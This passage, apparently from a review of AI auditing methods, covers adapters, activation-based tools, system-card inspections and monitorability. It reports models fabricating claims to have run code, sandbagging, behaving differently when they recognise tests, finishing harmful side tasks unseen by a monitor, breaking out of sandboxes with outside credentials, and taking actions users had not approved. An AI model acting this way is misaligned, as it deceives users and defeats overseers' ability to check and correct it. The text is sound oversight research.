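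### Methods that use the weights in other ways

Two newer methods use access to the weights to change the model under investigation. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned almost 600 models to have known behaviours, then used those models to train a single small set of extra weights, the adapter. Another model fine-tuned from the same original tends to describe its hidden behaviour when the adapter is added to it.

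On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. These comparison figures probably predate the correction to AuditBench. The benchmark's best black-box tool now reaches 58.0%, so if the adapter still scored 59% on the corrected models, it would lead that tool by only one percentage point.

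The adapter produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models, but it also produced many false ones. When Shenoy and colleagues added it to the original model, the model often described behaviours from the adapter's training examples. Ten earlier methods had failed to reliably identify Taylor's deliberately underperforming models. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform. An auditor could use this difference as a warning sign, but a single report would be weak evidence.

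The adapter may also work less well on behaviours that were in the model before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. The adapter described them correctly in 22% and 26% of responses when the behaviours were implanted after its training, but in 8% and 10% when they were already present. Ordinary questioning had revealed neither behaviour.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, instead measure how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They briefly train a random fraction $p$ of the adjustable weights on blatant examples of it, and calculate

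$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}.$$

A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer of its weights trained before it shows the behaviour openly, so its $R$ should be higher at small $p$. The fraction has to be in the right range, because training too few weights teaches the model nothing and training too many teaches any model the behaviour.

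This method separated seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, although Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly. They also tested it on behaviours that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B, an open language model, sometimes produces false claims to have run code. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger these claims, but none that trigger angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs. With $p$ at 5%, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviours.

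The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but must already suspect the behaviour to write the training examples. The method therefore helps to test a hypothesis but not to find one, the step where AuditBench's investigators often went wrong. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

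## Developers' inspections of the models they release

Developers who inspect a model before release have no known answer to check their findings against, because nobody has implanted a behaviour in it for them to find. They publish their findings in system cards, which are long documents that accompany a new model and mostly report tests of its behaviour. Some cards also describe what researchers found in the model's activations.

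Developers inspect a model's internals partly because it may behave well only when it recognises a test. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research.

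### Translating activations into words

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes one such inspection in detail, in about four of its more than 200 pages. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the model under study, one to write the description and one to reconstruct the activation from it. They acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward the text for being readable or true, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used NLAs to find cases where the model apparently recognised a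 test without mentioning it, and they checked these cases with other methods.

The inspection of Mythos 5.1 had three steps:

1. Anthropic took transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model.
2. An investigator, itself a Claude model, read each transcript together with the NLA's descriptions. It looked for places where the descriptions differed from what Mythos had written or went beyond it.
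3. Claude grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the groups.

Anthropic lists ten patterns, including leaving out a caveat the model apparently considered important and acting as if the user had approved something they had not. It gives examples of two of the patterns.

In the first example, Mythos rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies. It reported that in its runs the second "wins decisively", although it had no tool for running code. The NLA described the activations at those words as the model "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript alone shows that the claim was false, but the NLA's description is evidence that the model represented it as false, which would make it a fabrication rather than a mistake.

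In the second, Mythos talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the NLA described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example", among other things. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model viewed the conversation as a graded exercise. The evidence seems weaker here, because the phrase might only identify the kind of text. A model can also represent that a conversation looks artificial without this affecting its behavior. Testing whether it affected Mythos's behavior would require changing the activation and rerunning the conversation, which the published analysis does not include.

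It also gives no figure for how often the NLA's descriptions were wrong. In the separate test of NLAs described earlier, using reconstruction scores to separate true descriptions from fluent ones with a few false claims worked only slightly better than chance. Anthropic started from flagged transcripts, so the analysis can't be used to estimate how common the ten patterns are, and it would exclude any misbehaviour that the monitoring missed. All the activations came from the early snapshot, not the released model.

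The investigator also belongs to the same family as the model it investigated. Anthropic tested for one effect of this and found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour more leniently when told that Claude was responsible, but only by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. Any blind spots the two models share would be harder to measure than this leniency.

Anthropic concludes that the patterns resemble those in earlier models and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. In one pattern, though, the model did something it apparently represented as wrong and described it as routine. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had already reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive.

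### Suppressing the recognition of a test

An intervention can provide stronger evidence than a description. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic reported using one to find out whether the model would behave worse if it did not recognise that it was being tested.

To suppress a representation, researchers first need a direction for it. They can compare activations on texts that look like tests with activations on texts that don't. If $u$ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest intervention removes it from every activation:

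$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u.$$

For example, if $h = (4, 2)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h\cdot u = 4$ and $h' = (1.6, -1.2)$, which has no component along $u$. The researchers then repeat the tests and compare the model's behaviour.

According to AllThings.How, suppressing Opus 4.7's representations of being evaluated increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, but the site doesn't give the size of the increase. Fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the baseline behavioural audit mentioned evaluation. The intervention suggests that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour more than the number of mentions would indicate.

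It doesn't prove this, because a direction in the activations may carry other information, and removing it could damage the model in ways that make deception more likely. Removing random directions of similar strength would be a useful control. Anthropic said the finding needed further work, and released the model without fully resolving it. It had also given a near-final draft of the alignment section to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, for review. According to the review, Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure, and questions about the evaluation-awareness results remained open.

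### What the release judgements rested on

Anthropic seems to have based its overall judgement of Mythos 5.1 mainly on behaviour. Its summary of the alignment assessment cites an automated audit (about 4,100 investigations per model), monitoring of the model's use inside the company and an incident during external testing, but not the NLA analysis. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

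Even Anthropic's search for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was a black-box test. Anthropic had a grader model rate 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is somewhat reassuring, but auditors with only black-box access had already failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the argument for these ratings in eight main claims. The third is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Four claims support this one, and only one of them relies on the alignment assessment, which includes the white-box work. The other three rely on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment, and the training of the models in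 question. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to this report for Anthropic's judgement that the risk is low.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next card, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that Mythos 5.2's greater capabilities weakened the supporting claim about the alignment assessment. Anthropic kept its conclusion because it considered the other support sufficient. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but worries that if Anthropic only ever adjusts its previous argument, it may dismiss one small change after another until the argument no longer holds.

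The clearest published evidence that Mythos 5.2 improved is again behavioural. Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox, and the model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that it used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But if a model recognises such scenarios as tests, a low rate may not carry over to real use.

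### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool developed at Anthropic that could help an auditor find what a model has represented but not written. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens measures an activation's average effect on later outputs across many contexts to identify the concepts that the activation tends to make the model express.

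A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. If $s$ is the list of scores for the words the model might write and $h$ is an activation in a middle layer, a simplified version of the lens is

$$\text{reading of } h = \bar J h, \qquad \bar J = \text{average over contexts of } \frac{\partial s}{\partial h}.$$

Suppose a network has two activations, and its output layer maps the first to "cat" and the second to "dog", but the layer just before the output swaps them. For $h = (1, 0)$ before the swap, the older logit lens applies the output weights directly and gives "cat". The Jacobian accounts for the swap and gives "dog", which is the word the network will output.

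Because the matrix is averaged over contexts, it would give "cat" and "dog" equal scores if the later layer swapped the activations in only half of them. The lens therefore works best for activations that push the model towards the same words in most contexts, and a concept whose effect depends heavily on context could be hard to see.

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of representations that the lens finds. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is the small part of its activity available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while the rest proceeds automatically. The lens gives causal evidence for the link to report, since it measures how changes in an activation would affect the output. The workspace claim also requires the same representations to serve reasoning and control. According to Bownds, the representations had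 all five properties that Gurnee and colleagues tested.

An auditor could use the lens to look for words such as "test" or "fake" in the activations of a model that never writes them. The lens would be much less useful for showing that something is absent. If most of a model's processing lies outside the J-space, as the theory implies, finding nothing shows only that the auditor saw no sign of a concept among those the model was ready to express. A harmful habit that works automatically might never appear in the J-space.

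The published reactions are not fully independent. Anthropic invited several experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey, and that Gurnee and colleagues changed the report partly in response. This scrutiny is useful, but it is not a replication of the analysis on Claude. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method. It also cautions that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

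### Activations and written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. Reading this text is much easier than interpreting activations, but it is only part of the model's output. Nanda's small transformer added numbers modulo 113 entirely in its activations, without writing any intermediate steps.

Larger models can also complete complicated tasks without writing much. In one test, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete a software task and a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of a monitor that could read everything it wrote, including any reasoning. With extended thinking turned off and a limit of one short sentence per turn, the model still completed the side task in about half of its attempts. Across all the prompts Anthropic tried, its highest rate of completing the side task undetected was about 22% with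 extended thinking off and 13% with it on.

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, in a model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Someone reading Astra's reasoning would therefore be less likely to notice misbehaviour. OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that comes largely from tests in which it told the models to do so. It found no evidence that the models hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

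OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. The two results are compatible, since a model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. But if violations are harder to catch, the lower violation rate is harder to verify wherever the evidence comes from reading the model's reasoning.

Several researchers expect models' written reasoning to become less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more calculation before the model writes a word. The experts it quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's own researchers described chain-of-thought monitoring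 as valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper. If the written reasoning does become less informative, auditors will depend more on tools that read activations, and nobody has established how accurate those tools are on released models.

### Outside checks and legal duties

Developers choose which of their findings to publish. Anthropic introduces the ten patterns in Mythos 5.1 as a selection of "interesting behaviors", so readers can't tell what else Anthropic found with the NLA. In his earlier commentary *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly mentioned tests without giving their results. He found several cases of the same omission in Anthropic's much longer card.

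Outside evaluators don't necessarily fill this gap. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before its release, mainly to find out how much it might speed up AI research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR had ten business days of access through an ordinary API, which let it send the model inputs and receive outputs. It would have needed more than this to check Anthropic's claims about activations. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

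Legal duties may not ensure that anyone inspects a model's internal representations. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The framework sets out procedures for assessing and reducing risks, and Anthropic engages external evaluators as part of it. The California act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. It doesn't prescribe a technical method for those assessments, so a developer could comply without anyone examining the model's activations.
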